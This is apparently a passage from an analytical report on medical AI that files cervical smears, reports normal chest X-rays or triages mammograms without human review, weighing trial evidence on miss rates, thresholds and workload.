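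The 3,000 cases include only closed ones, so the whole test has to be larger. With the average UK mix of bowel biopsies and a sensitivity of 0.99, IGUANA would close about 193 of every 1,000 slides. A laboratory would have to process about 15,500 slides to get 3,000 closed ones, and at that sensitivity it would expect about 100 misses among the closed slides instead of none.

The hospital would also learn little about small groups of patients from a clean result. If 2% of the 3,000 closed cases came from patients with persistent diarrhoea and a particular medical history, the upper bound for those 60 cases would be about 5%. A low average also doesn't guarantee that each case is below the cost threshold, because cases that only just qualify for closure are riskier than the rest. The hospital could sample those cases more heavily, but would then have to allow for this when calculating the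 overall rate. At 60 closed cases a week, reading 3,000 would take nearly a year, and a software update during that time could mean starting again.

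## Cervical smears filed without human review

As early as 1998, US laboratories could use a machine to decide which cervical smears to file without human review. A cervical smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. Laboratory staff called cytoscreeners search smears under a microscope for early signs of cancer, and most of the time they find nothing. The machine, called AutoPap, was made by NeoPath and later renamed FocalPoint. It picked out the smears least likely to contain abnormal cells.

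The FDA first approved AutoPap in September 1995, only for rechecking smears that a person had already read, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* register. When NeoPath asked to use AutoPap for the first reading, an FDA panel advised against it in September 1996 and called for prospective studies, as The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported. NeoPath then submitted data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with usual practice.

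### How the ranking worked

AutoPap scanned each slide and ranked it by how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. The approval notice, reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allowed the system to label up to 25% of successfully processed slides "no further review". Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk", and at first they could use it only on conventional smears, which a doctor or nurse spreads directly onto the glass. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that its use was extended in 2001 to SurePath, a brand of liquid-based slide. For these slides, the cells go into a vial of fluid, and a machine then deposits them on the glass in a cleaner, more even layer.

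The 25% limit applied only to slides that the machine could process. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, 977 of 9,665 specimens (10.1%) did not qualify for scanning, and 12 of those were abnormal. At that rate, a laboratory could file at most about 22.5% of all its slides without human review.

As a quality check, the system also had to select at least 15% of processed slides for a second manual review. The current manufacturer, BD, says it selects the slides most likely to be abnormal. This is a sensible way to find abnormal cells that a screener has overlooked, but it is a poor test of the filed slides, because those are the least likely to be abnormal.

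### The MAVARIC trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) describes the publicly funded British trial that provides the best independent evidence on the technology. A Manchester laboratory randomly divided smears from 72,837 women into two groups. Staff read 24,566 smears only manually. They read the other 48,271 with the machine's help, and then staff who did not know the first result read them manually. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results, so no woman depended on the machine alone.

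The trial used two systems. FocalPoint filed some slides without human review and, on each of the rest, directed the screener to ten small areas called fields of view. The ThinPrep Imaging System showed the screener 22 fields on every slide but did not rank slides, so it could not file any. With either system, a screener who saw something suspicious examined the whole slide.

The main outcome was the detection of CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to need treatment. Manual reading detected 660 cases and machine-assisted reading detected 608, or 8% fewer. Assisted reading missed 83 cases that manual reading found, and found 31 that manual reading missed. It also produced slightly fewer false alarms.

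A review panel re-examined 61 of the smears on which only the assisted reading had missed the disease. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells but the screener had not recognised them, so most of the lost sensitivity arose on the joint pathway, where a person reviewed what the machine had selected. Some of these cells lay at the edge of a field, and others were hard to interpret without the rest of the slide. Boredom may also have contributed, since all five screeners strongly agreed that the assisted work was more monotonous.

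### What filing would have missed

FocalPoint labelled 4,569 of 20,882 slides (21.9%) "no further review". Those slides contained 10 of the 321 cases of CIN2+ (3.1%). FocalPoint did even better on routine screening smears, which exclude those from women already under investigation or follow-up. The following table divides the routine smears by rank, with those FocalPoint did not file split into five groups.

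| FocalPoint's ranking | Routine slides | CIN2+ | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 3,740 | 2 | 1 in 1,870 |
| Lowest-risk fifth of the rest | 2,910 | 9 | 1 in 323 |
| Second-lowest fifth | 2,745 | 12 | 1 in 229 |
| Middle fifth | 2,717 | 20 | 1 in 136 |
| Second-highest fifth | 2,708 | 27 | 1 in 100 |
| Highest-risk fifth | 2,411 | 152 | 1 in 16 |

Filing 3,740 routine slides at random would have missed about 48 of the 222 cases, compared with two when the slides were chosen by the ranking. With a higher limit that included the next group, the laboratory would have filed 39% of routine slides instead of 22%, but missed 11 cases.

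Finding those two cases by hand meant reading all 3,740 slides. At the manual reading speed in the trial's workload survey, including the quick second look most slides get, that is roughly 250 hours per case found. Whether the time is well spent depends on the weight given to a missed case, as in the cost formula for thresholds.

Kitchener and colleagues call the category very reliable, which seems fair for routine smears, but two misses are too few for a precise estimate. The true miss rate could be about 3% of CIN2+. The laboratory could not retrieve about 11% of the FocalPoint slides from storage for this analysis. Few women with two normal readings were examined further, so the count leaves out most disease that both the machine and the screener missed.

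The other eight misses came from 829 filed non-routine slides, a rate of about 1 in 104. Closer investigation probably explains part of the difference from routine slides, because doctors referred 11% of these women for an examination of the cervix, compared with 0.7% of the women with filed routine smears. Still, the figures support the FDA's decision to keep high-risk slides out of the AI-only pathway.

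A brief human check added little protection. Staff gave each filed slide a rapid review of about 90 seconds before the full manual reading. This review would have missed the four most serious cases among them, including an early invasive cancer. An earlier study by Bulgaresi and colleagues, summarised by Kitchener and colleagues, used rapid review to audit 24,503 filed slides and found 31 with possible abnormalities. The study's estimated negative predictive value was 99.99%, but only about half of the women asked to have a repeat smear did so.

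### Obstacles to wider use

Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing automation-assisted reading in the NHS because it was less sensitive, but thought filing deserved further consideration. A laboratory could have bought only the ranking machine and read the remaining slides as usual. This would have saved money, but reading every slide would still have been preferable if the NHS was willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ detected. The calculation included non-routine slides, where most of the misses occurred, so it probably understates the case for filing routine ones.

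The full assisted system let a screener read 60–80% more slides a day, but the cost of the equipment offset much of the saving. The trial's prices also depended on machines running at full capacity, which would have required more slides than NHS laboratories typically handled. A health service might have had to merge laboratories to make the purchase worthwhile.

Changes in slide preparation also divided the market. Liquid-based slides suited automation, but each manufacturer's scanner worked only with its own brand of slide. A laboratory that chose ThinPrep slides for other reasons got a system with no category for slides that could be filed without human review.

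The larger change was in the screening test itself. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and a laboratory can test for it without looking at any cells. By 2021, countries including Australia, the Netherlands, the UK and Finland had moved to HPV testing as the first step (Canadian Partnership Against Cancer, 2021). In these programmes, only women who test positive need a smear reading. The HPV test therefore screens out the low-risk cases that AutoPap was designed to file, before there is a slide to rank.

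### Digital cytology in 2025 and 2026

Software may still help read the smears that remain. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) modelled 198 scenarios to find when computer assistance would be worth its cost in a programme that tests for HPV first. Staff shortages are one reason for the interest. IBMS, the UK professional body for biomedical scientists, cites a survey that found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology-related posts. It also says that the UK's National Screening Committee is still assembling evidence on digital cytology.

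Newer systems photograph the whole slide, and mostly the software and a person review it together. The FDA describes the algorithm in Hologic's Genius system as one "to assist in review" of digital images. Some researchers would go further. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, suggests that software could exclude most women with normal smears. Cytologists in the study confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI called normal, though much of that high rate is due to the low prevalence of disease among the women screened. *Closing the Automation Gap* describes software for a special stain used on samples from HPV-positive people, and presents assisted and fully automatic reading as possible uses.

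A smaller randomised trial gives some reason to keep human review. In *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer*, cytopathologists using AI raised fewer false alarms than the AI alone, with similar sensitivity.

It is unclear whether any laboratory was still filing slides without human review in 2025 or 2026. BD still listed FocalPoint as a system that ranks slides in April 2026, and in July the FDA register showed no withdrawal date for its approval. The register lists the approval of PAPNET, an early competitor, as having ended in 2009. An approval can remain in force even if no laboratory uses the filing category.

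### A fixed share compared with a confidence threshold

The 25% limit closes the lowest-ranked quarter of cases, whatever their scores, while a confidence threshold can close any number of cases. The two rules can therefore respond differently when prevalence changes.

Suppose software gives low scores to 30% of healthy smears and 1% of abnormal ones, medium scores to 50% of healthy smears and 19% of abnormal ones, and high scores to the rest. One laboratory files every low-scoring smear, and another always files the lowest-scoring 25%. Each receives 10,000 smears, of which 5% are abnormal at first and 40% are abnormal after HPV testing removes most of the healthy women from the caseload.

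| Abnormal smears | Threshold: filed / missed | Fixed 25%: filed / missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,855 / 5 | 2,500 / 4 |
| 40% | 1,840 / 40 | 2,500 / 173 |

At 5%, the fixed share is slightly wasteful, because people read 355 low-scoring smears that the threshold would have filed without review. At 40%, there are too few low-scoring smears to fill the quota, so the second laboratory also files 660 with middling scores, about a fifth of which are abnormal. Overall, one in 14 of the smears it files is abnormal.

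At this threshold, the AI files fewer smears without human review, but one in 46 of those filed is abnormal, up from one in 571. The laboratory would therefore still need to recalibrate the scores.

With a fixed share, whether a person reads a woman's smear also depends on the other patients' smears. The same smear might be filed without review in a week with many abnormal cases but read in a week with few, even though her risk is the same.

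But a limit on the share protects against a failure that a threshold would miss. Suppose a new stain causes the software to give every smear a low score. In the caseload with 5% abnormal, a laboratory using the threshold would file all 10,000 smears, including 500 abnormal ones. With a 25% limit, it would file only 2,500, including about 125 abnormal ones even if the ranking had become random. A laboratory can combine the two rules by filing only smears that score below the threshold and stopping to investigate if these exceed 25% of the caseload. AutoPap's approval left room for this, because it let laboratories file "up to" 25% of smears without review.

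## Chest radiographs reported as normal by software

Software can now report some chest X-rays under a rule much like AutoPap's, issuing the final report only for the images least likely to be abnormal. According to Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, the NHS performed 7.9 million chest X-rays in the year to April 2022, so even a small share handled this way would amount to many reports.

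The software gives each image a score for how likely it is to be abnormal. An image that scores below a very low threshold counts as "high-confidence normal", and the software issues its report. Every other image goes to the usual readers. Many of those are normal too, but their scores are not low enough to rule out disease.

### ChestLink

In March 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced European certification (a class IIb CE mark) for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* presents it as the first approved imaging software to make a diagnosis by itself. Fischer's *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (2022) says the certificate allowed sales in 32 European countries. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the consultancy Hardian Health prefers the term "partial autonomy",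 which seems fairer, since most images still go to a person.

Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for letting its ChestLink software report only normal X-rays on its own. Radiologists often disagree about faint findings, so the company limits ChestLink to X-rays that any of them would call normal. The software also has only the image, whereas a radiologist knows some of the patient's history. Oxipit recommends that a hospital first run ChestLink on past X-rays to estimate how many it could report without a person, then have it draft reports for people to check, and only then let it issue final reports.

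The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). It sells ChestLink in Europe and is seeking approval elsewhere. In June 2025, Oxipit announced that Norway's Vestre Viken Health Trust had joined a pilot to evaluate the software (Oxipit, 2025). At a debate in December 2025, the retired chest radiologist Warren Gefter said that autonomous reading of normal X-rays was already under way (Carey, *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*). It is unclear how many hospitals let software issue these reports without a person checking them. UK radiation rules still require a person to sign the report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

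### Two studies in Danish hospitals

In 2023, Plesner, Müller and colleagues published an external test of ChestLink, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They used X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, including emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients. Three chest radiologists examined the images to set the reference standard. They found abnormalities in 1,100 patients, including critical ones in 617.

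ChestLink referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist (a sensitivity of 99.1%), including 616 of the 617 critical ones (99.8%). It would have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal without a radiologist, which is 28.0% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of the total. Ten of the 130 X-rays it would have reported as normal were abnormal, including one that was critical.

The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it sent 91% of all the X-rays to a radiologist, and sending every X-ray would give a sensitivity of 100%. Radiologists writing for a patient's doctor may also leave out trivial changes that the reference standard counted.

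The group's second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), asked a more practical question, which was whether an X-ray showed anything worth remarking on. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,961 X-rays without seeing the software's output. They called 1,231 remarkable and 730 unremarkable, according to MedImaging's *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Analysis Shows Promise in Clinical Practice*. The team adapted a commercial tool to give a probability for each image, and tried three thresholds. The counts below follow from the percentages in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*

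| Sensitivity for remarkable X-rays | Unremarkable X-rays closed | Remarkable X-rays closed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 |
| 99% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 |
| 98% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 |

The middle threshold looks like the best trade-off. Loosening it to 98% closes about 54 more X-rays, but about 13 of these, nearly one in four, are remarkable.

At about the same sensitivity as the original radiologists' reports, 87.2%, the software had critical misses in 2.2% of cases and the radiologists in 1.1%, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Plesner thinks the radiologists had fewer because they interpret an X-ray with the patient's condition in mind. He concludes that software must be more sensitive than a radiologist before it issues normal reports. Wright, in *AI Tool Helps Identify Unremarkable Chest X-Rays*, reports that at a sensitivity of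 95.4% the software did at least as well as radiologists on critical misses. All three thresholds in the table are stricter than that, but Plesner wants a trial on new patients before hospitals adopt any of them.

### General-practice referrals in two NHS trusts

Smith and colleagues studied Behold.ai's red dot software after two English hospital trusts had begun using it on chest X-rays ordered by general practitioners (GPs). Over six weeks in 2023, the trusts processed 4,654 of these X-rays, and the software classed 930 as high-confidence normal. Radiologists found 36 of the 930 to be abnormal, a negative predictive value of 96%. The paper's headline error rate of 0.77% is those 36 as a share of all 4,654 X-rays, including the ones the software did not class as high-confidence normal.

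Ten of the 36 errors involved long-standing bone changes, such as old rib fractures, and nine involved images too poor for anyone to be sure they were normal. None of the 36 was on the team's list of potentially serious findings. However, finding no serious misses among 930 images is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 310, by the 3/*n* rule.

The company had set a threshold for each trust using about 1,000 earlier X-rays, and for the study the team afterwards adjusted both thresholds so that the software closed 20% of X-rays. The paper describes these as removed from the workload, but three outside radiologists checked every one, nearly always within 24 hours. One of them did 84% of the checks. The radiologists knew which images they were auditing, so the software's answer may have influenced them. Nobody gave the other X-rays the same check, so the study has no figure for sensitivity.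 All five authors worked for Behold.ai or held stock or options in it.

Having someone check every X-ray that the software reports as normal only shifts the reading to that person. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists instead report a random sample, because the usual audits of disagreements between readers don't work without a human reader. They also suggest giving radiologists some normal X-rays at random to keep their judgement of "normal" from drifting. The same images could perhaps serve both purposes.

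### A year-long silent trial

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a tool called Annalise CXR Enterprise in the background at five NHS hospital sites for 12 months, without affecting patients' care. The tool analysed 63,083 X-rays and labelled 12,422 (20%) normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%.

Experts reviewed the cases where the software disagreed with the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give this as 0.05% of all X-rays, but the rate is 0.25% among the images the software called normal. That is more than twice the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example, which counted a missed disease as much as 1,000 reviews. The true rate could be higher, because this review, like CAIMAN's, covered only disagreements. Storey and colleagues suggest moving the X-rays that the software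 calls normal down the reporting queue, so a person would still read them, but later.

### Hospital patients and general-practice patients

The share of X-rays that ChestLink reported as normal was more than twice as large in primary care as in the Danish hospitals. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) ran the software on 9,579 X-rays from health centres in Oulu, Finland, for *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, a study conducted with Oxipit. The table gives both sets of results per 1,000 X-rays.

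| | Danish hospitals | Oulu health centres |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays | 281 | 485 |
| Share of normal X-rays closed | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| Normal X-rays closed | 78 | 177 |

If 485 of every 1,000 X-rays at the Danish hospitals had been normal and ChestLink had still closed 28.0% of those, it would have closed 136 per 1,000. The larger number of normal X-rays in Oulu therefore accounts for about 58 of the 99 extra closures there. The other 41 came from ChestLink closing a larger share of the normal X-rays. This may be because health-centre patients have fewer borderline changes that raise the score of a normal image.

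Some of the gap arises because the Finnish team counted X-rays with trivial findings as normal and the Danish team did not. A comparison within the Danish study avoids this problem. ChestLink could close 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays in that study, according to RSNA (the Radiological Society of North America), compared with 7.8% of all X-rays.

Oxipit says that up to 80% of X-rays in primary care may be normal and that ChestLink can automate up to 30% of the workload. These figures are consistent, since automatically reporting 36.4% of the normal X-rays would remove 29% of a caseload that was 80% normal. But fewer than half of the X-rays in Oulu were normal. ChestLink also issues normal reports only for adults X-rayed upright, with the beam passing from back to front, and many hospital patients are too ill to stand. The Danish 7.8% is a share of back-to-front images, so if other views made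 up a third of a hospital's chest X-rays, the saving would fall to 5.2%.

The reduction in workload can depend as much on the choice of software and threshold as on the patients. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, 29% of X-rays were normal, about the same as in the Danish hospitals. The software identified half of these as normal, which could reduce radiologists’ workload by 15%.

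### What counts as normal

The Finnish error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. ChestLink closed 1,701 X-rays, and the original radiologists had reported something abnormal in 156 of them, or one in 11. Two radiologists then re-read the 156 and dismissed 147 of the findings, including healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lung's lining. That left nine errors, or one in 189. In the first Danish study, which counted every abnormality, one in 13 closed X-rays was abnormal, so the software may have performed much the same in both countries.

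Studies also differ on which findings are serious. One of the nine Finnish errors was a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which Keski-Filppula and colleagues say has little clinical relevance. Smith and colleagues, however, list pleural effusion among potentially serious findings.

A loose definition is defensible, because a GP who orders an X-ray mostly wants to know whether there is anything to treat. Smith and colleagues report that doctors at the two trusts would not have called many of the 36 errors abnormal, and that a definition closer to everyday practice reduces the number to 22. But they recounted after seeing the errors. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals use such software, and want manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

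### Earlier images and the patient's history

Radiologists can compare an X-ray with the patient's previous ones, but a tool that analyses a single image can't detect that a heart within the normal range is clearly larger than it was a year ago. One finding dismissed in Oulu was a slightly prominent right hilum, the area where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. An earlier X-ray might have shown whether this was new, which would matter because an enlarged hilum can be a sign of cancer.

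In most cases, the lack of earlier images should waste time rather than endanger patients. An old scar that has not changed for ten years may look suspicious on its own, and the software will then leave the X-ray to a radiologist. The danger is a new change too slight to raise the score. A hospital could send every patient with a previous abnormal X-ray to a radiologist, much as the COBIx proposal does with transplant patients, but the software would then close fewer X-rays.

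The patient's symptoms also matter. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Under their proposed workflow, the GP, who knows about these symptoms, could ask a radiologist to review the image. This protects the patient only if the automatic report does not reassure the GP too much.

### Using the software to catch missed disease

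In the first Danish study, the original reports failed to identify 39 of 597 critical X-rays as critical, while ChestLink would have reported only one of 617 as normal. Another objection to a normal-only rule is that it wastes the software's ability to find what people overlook. But ChestLink missed so few because it left nine in ten of all X-rays for a radiologist, and a warning on nearly every image would not help a radiologist decide where to look.

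A hospital can use the software both to report normal X-rays and to help radiologists read the rest, if it also identifies particular findings. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the X-rays that ChestLink does not close reach the radiologist with any of 75 kinds of finding marked on the image. The radiologist then reads them with the AI's help, but in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

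The software could instead act as a second reader, checking the radiologist's finished report and returning the X-ray if it finds something the report omits. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* tested whether software could find such omissions. This kind of check already seems to have a market. At the December 2025 debate, the London radiologist Shah Islam said that UK remote-reporting services had more paid contracts for chest X-ray AI than the NHS did, and that they used it to reduce reporting discrepancies.

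## Breast screening: how many people should read each mammogram

A chest X-ray usually has one reader, so software that decides the case alone removes the only human reader. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, although several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. A European screening programme can therefore use AI to replace one reader or both, and can choose differently for different women.

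The two readers work independently, and programmes combine their opinions in different ways. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, both meet with a senior radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Córdoba, Spain, either reader can recall a woman without discussion, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. Two readers still miss some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

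### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a scheme called decision referral, in which the AI acts only when it is confident. It gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and uses two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the software drafts a normal report.
- Between the thresholds, a radiologist reads the images without seeing the AI's opinion, so a doubtful prediction cannot mislead them.
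- Above the upper threshold, the radiologist also reads without the AI's opinion. If they call the images normal, a warning asks them to look again.

CoDoC also leaves the middle scores to clinicians, but it lets the software decide on the highest and lowest scores, whereas here a person makes the final decision on suspicious images.

The team simulated the scheme on past examinations from the German programme. The table shows results for two screening sites that supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The lower threshold varies from row to row, and the upper one stays the same.

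| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly closed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Decision referral, fewest closed | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, most closed | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |

Leibig and colleagues report that, at the main setting, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the unaided radiologist. The extra sensitivity must come from the warnings, because closing images as normal can only add missed cancers. The team set the lower threshold so that about 97% of cancers scored above it. The software would therefore have drafted normal reports for the other 3%.

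The comparison is with one radiologist, before the second reader and the consensus conference. Double reading had found all the cancers in the data, so its sensitivity is 100% by construction. The evaluation therefore could not count cancers that both readers had missed, whether the software detected them or closed those cases.

Old images also cannot show how radiologists would respond to the AI. In their simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would sign every drafted normal report and accept every warning. In practice, a radiologist might correct some drafts, or start to dismiss warnings after a run of false ones. The researchers acknowledge that only a prospective study can measure this.

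If only one of the two readers lets the software close images, the other still reads all of them. If both do so with the same thresholds, nobody reads the closed images. Leibig and colleagues point out that the second arrangement would save more work than replacing one reader entirely, but they did not test it.

### PRAIM: the warnings in use

The Berlin company Vara funded the simulation and sells a later version of the software. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied that version at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, and two people still read every examination. Christian Leibig and Stefan Bunk of Vara worked on both the simulation and PRAIM papers.

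Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the AI. After statistical adjustment, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The radiologists' choices about when to use the AI left the AI group with more examinations that the software classified as normal, so that group probably had fewer cancers to find.

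The warning appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 (48%), compared with the 100% assumed in the simulation. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all cancers in the AI group, although the other reader might have found some of these cancers anyway.

PRAIM also gives an idea of what human readers add on examinations that software would close. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal. Readers recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven across the whole AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower, instead of 2.5%. Readers spent a mean of 39 seconds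 on each tagged examination and 67 seconds on each of the others, so leaving the tagged 59% unread would have saved a little under half of the reading time.

But the 20 cancers may understate how many the software missed. It also scored the control group's images, but no one saw the results. Among the 107,164 images it classified as normal, readers found 25 cancers, or about one in 4,300, compared with one in 7,700 in the AI group. Seeing the tag may have made radiologists less watchful, an effect called automation bias. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small, the allocation was not random, and radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group than in the control group. Neither count includes cancers that the software and both readers missed.

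### Interval cancers as a test

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Counting these cancers is the best available way to find out what screening missed, because the count doesn't depend on anyone having seen the cancer on the mammogram.

The interval cancer rate is an imperfect measure because some cancers grow quickly or do not show on the images. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 of them (31.1%) and nothing suspicious in the other 82. Even perfect readers would therefore have caught only about a third of these cancers at screening, unless software can detect signs that people cannot see in hindsight. Studies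 must also include many women and follow them for a long time, because interval cancers are rare and take up to two or three years to appear, depending on the programme.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. With the AI's support, one reader assessed examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two assessed those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248.

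AJMC reported that after at least two years of follow-up, the AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result met the trial's test for being no worse than double reading, but the interval is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the rate to an 18% increase.

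The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were at least 2 cm across or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). However, these are subgroups, and the total number of interval cancers did not differ significantly. The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) is therefore too strong in presenting the differences as an established effect of the AI.

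MASAI is good evidence that one reader with AI can replace two for most women, but a person read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether software can replace both readers. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, told ScienceBlog that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

### When finding more cancer is not a benefit

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused the woman trouble. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that she did not need. Nobody can tell whether a particular woman's cancer was overdiagnosed.

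One concern about PRAIM is that most of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. The DCIS rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, out of a total rise of one cancer per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Another concern is that high-grade invasive cancers fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Help from an AI should not make the most aggressive cancers rarer at screening, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not remove.

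In MASAI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, argues that the increase is a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small invasive cancer can be an overdiagnosis, particularly if it grows slowly.

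The interval cancers offer a partial check. If the AI group's 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about the same amount, but they fell by 0.2. The rest would have appeared at or after a later screening round, or never. In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says her team will study the next round. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

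Possible overdiagnosis also affects how to interpret the trial's sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so overdiagnosed cancers raise it. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detection alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

### AITIC: low-risk images with no reader

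Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested an AI-only pathway in the AITIC trial in Córdoba. The fullest account of the results cited here is OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women had their images assessed in two ways. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software scored the images from 1 to 10 and labelled those scoring 1 to 7 normal, with no radiologist reading them. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

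| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found by this strategy only | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found more cancers with about a third of the readings. It also recalled 14.8% more women, although the trial had allowed an increase of at most 5%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that the recall rate was noninferior, which does not fit those figures.

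The AI-only part of the strategy found none of the extra cancers. It could only miss cancers, and it missed 11 among the 19,917 examinations that the software had labelled normal. The other 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed were in images that two radiologists had read with the AI's help. As in the MAVARIC trial of cervical smears, more of the missed cases were among those that people had read than among those left to the software.

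Finding those 11 cancers took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. At PRAIM's 39 seconds per reading, each cancer took roughly 39 hours of radiologists' time to find. The real figure is probably higher because nearly half the women had tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin X-ray slices and takes longer to read.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were on tomosynthesis examinations. Allegretto reports that the AI strategy reduced workload by 62.1% for ordinary mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis. These percentages can be used to estimate how many examinations of each type the software closed.

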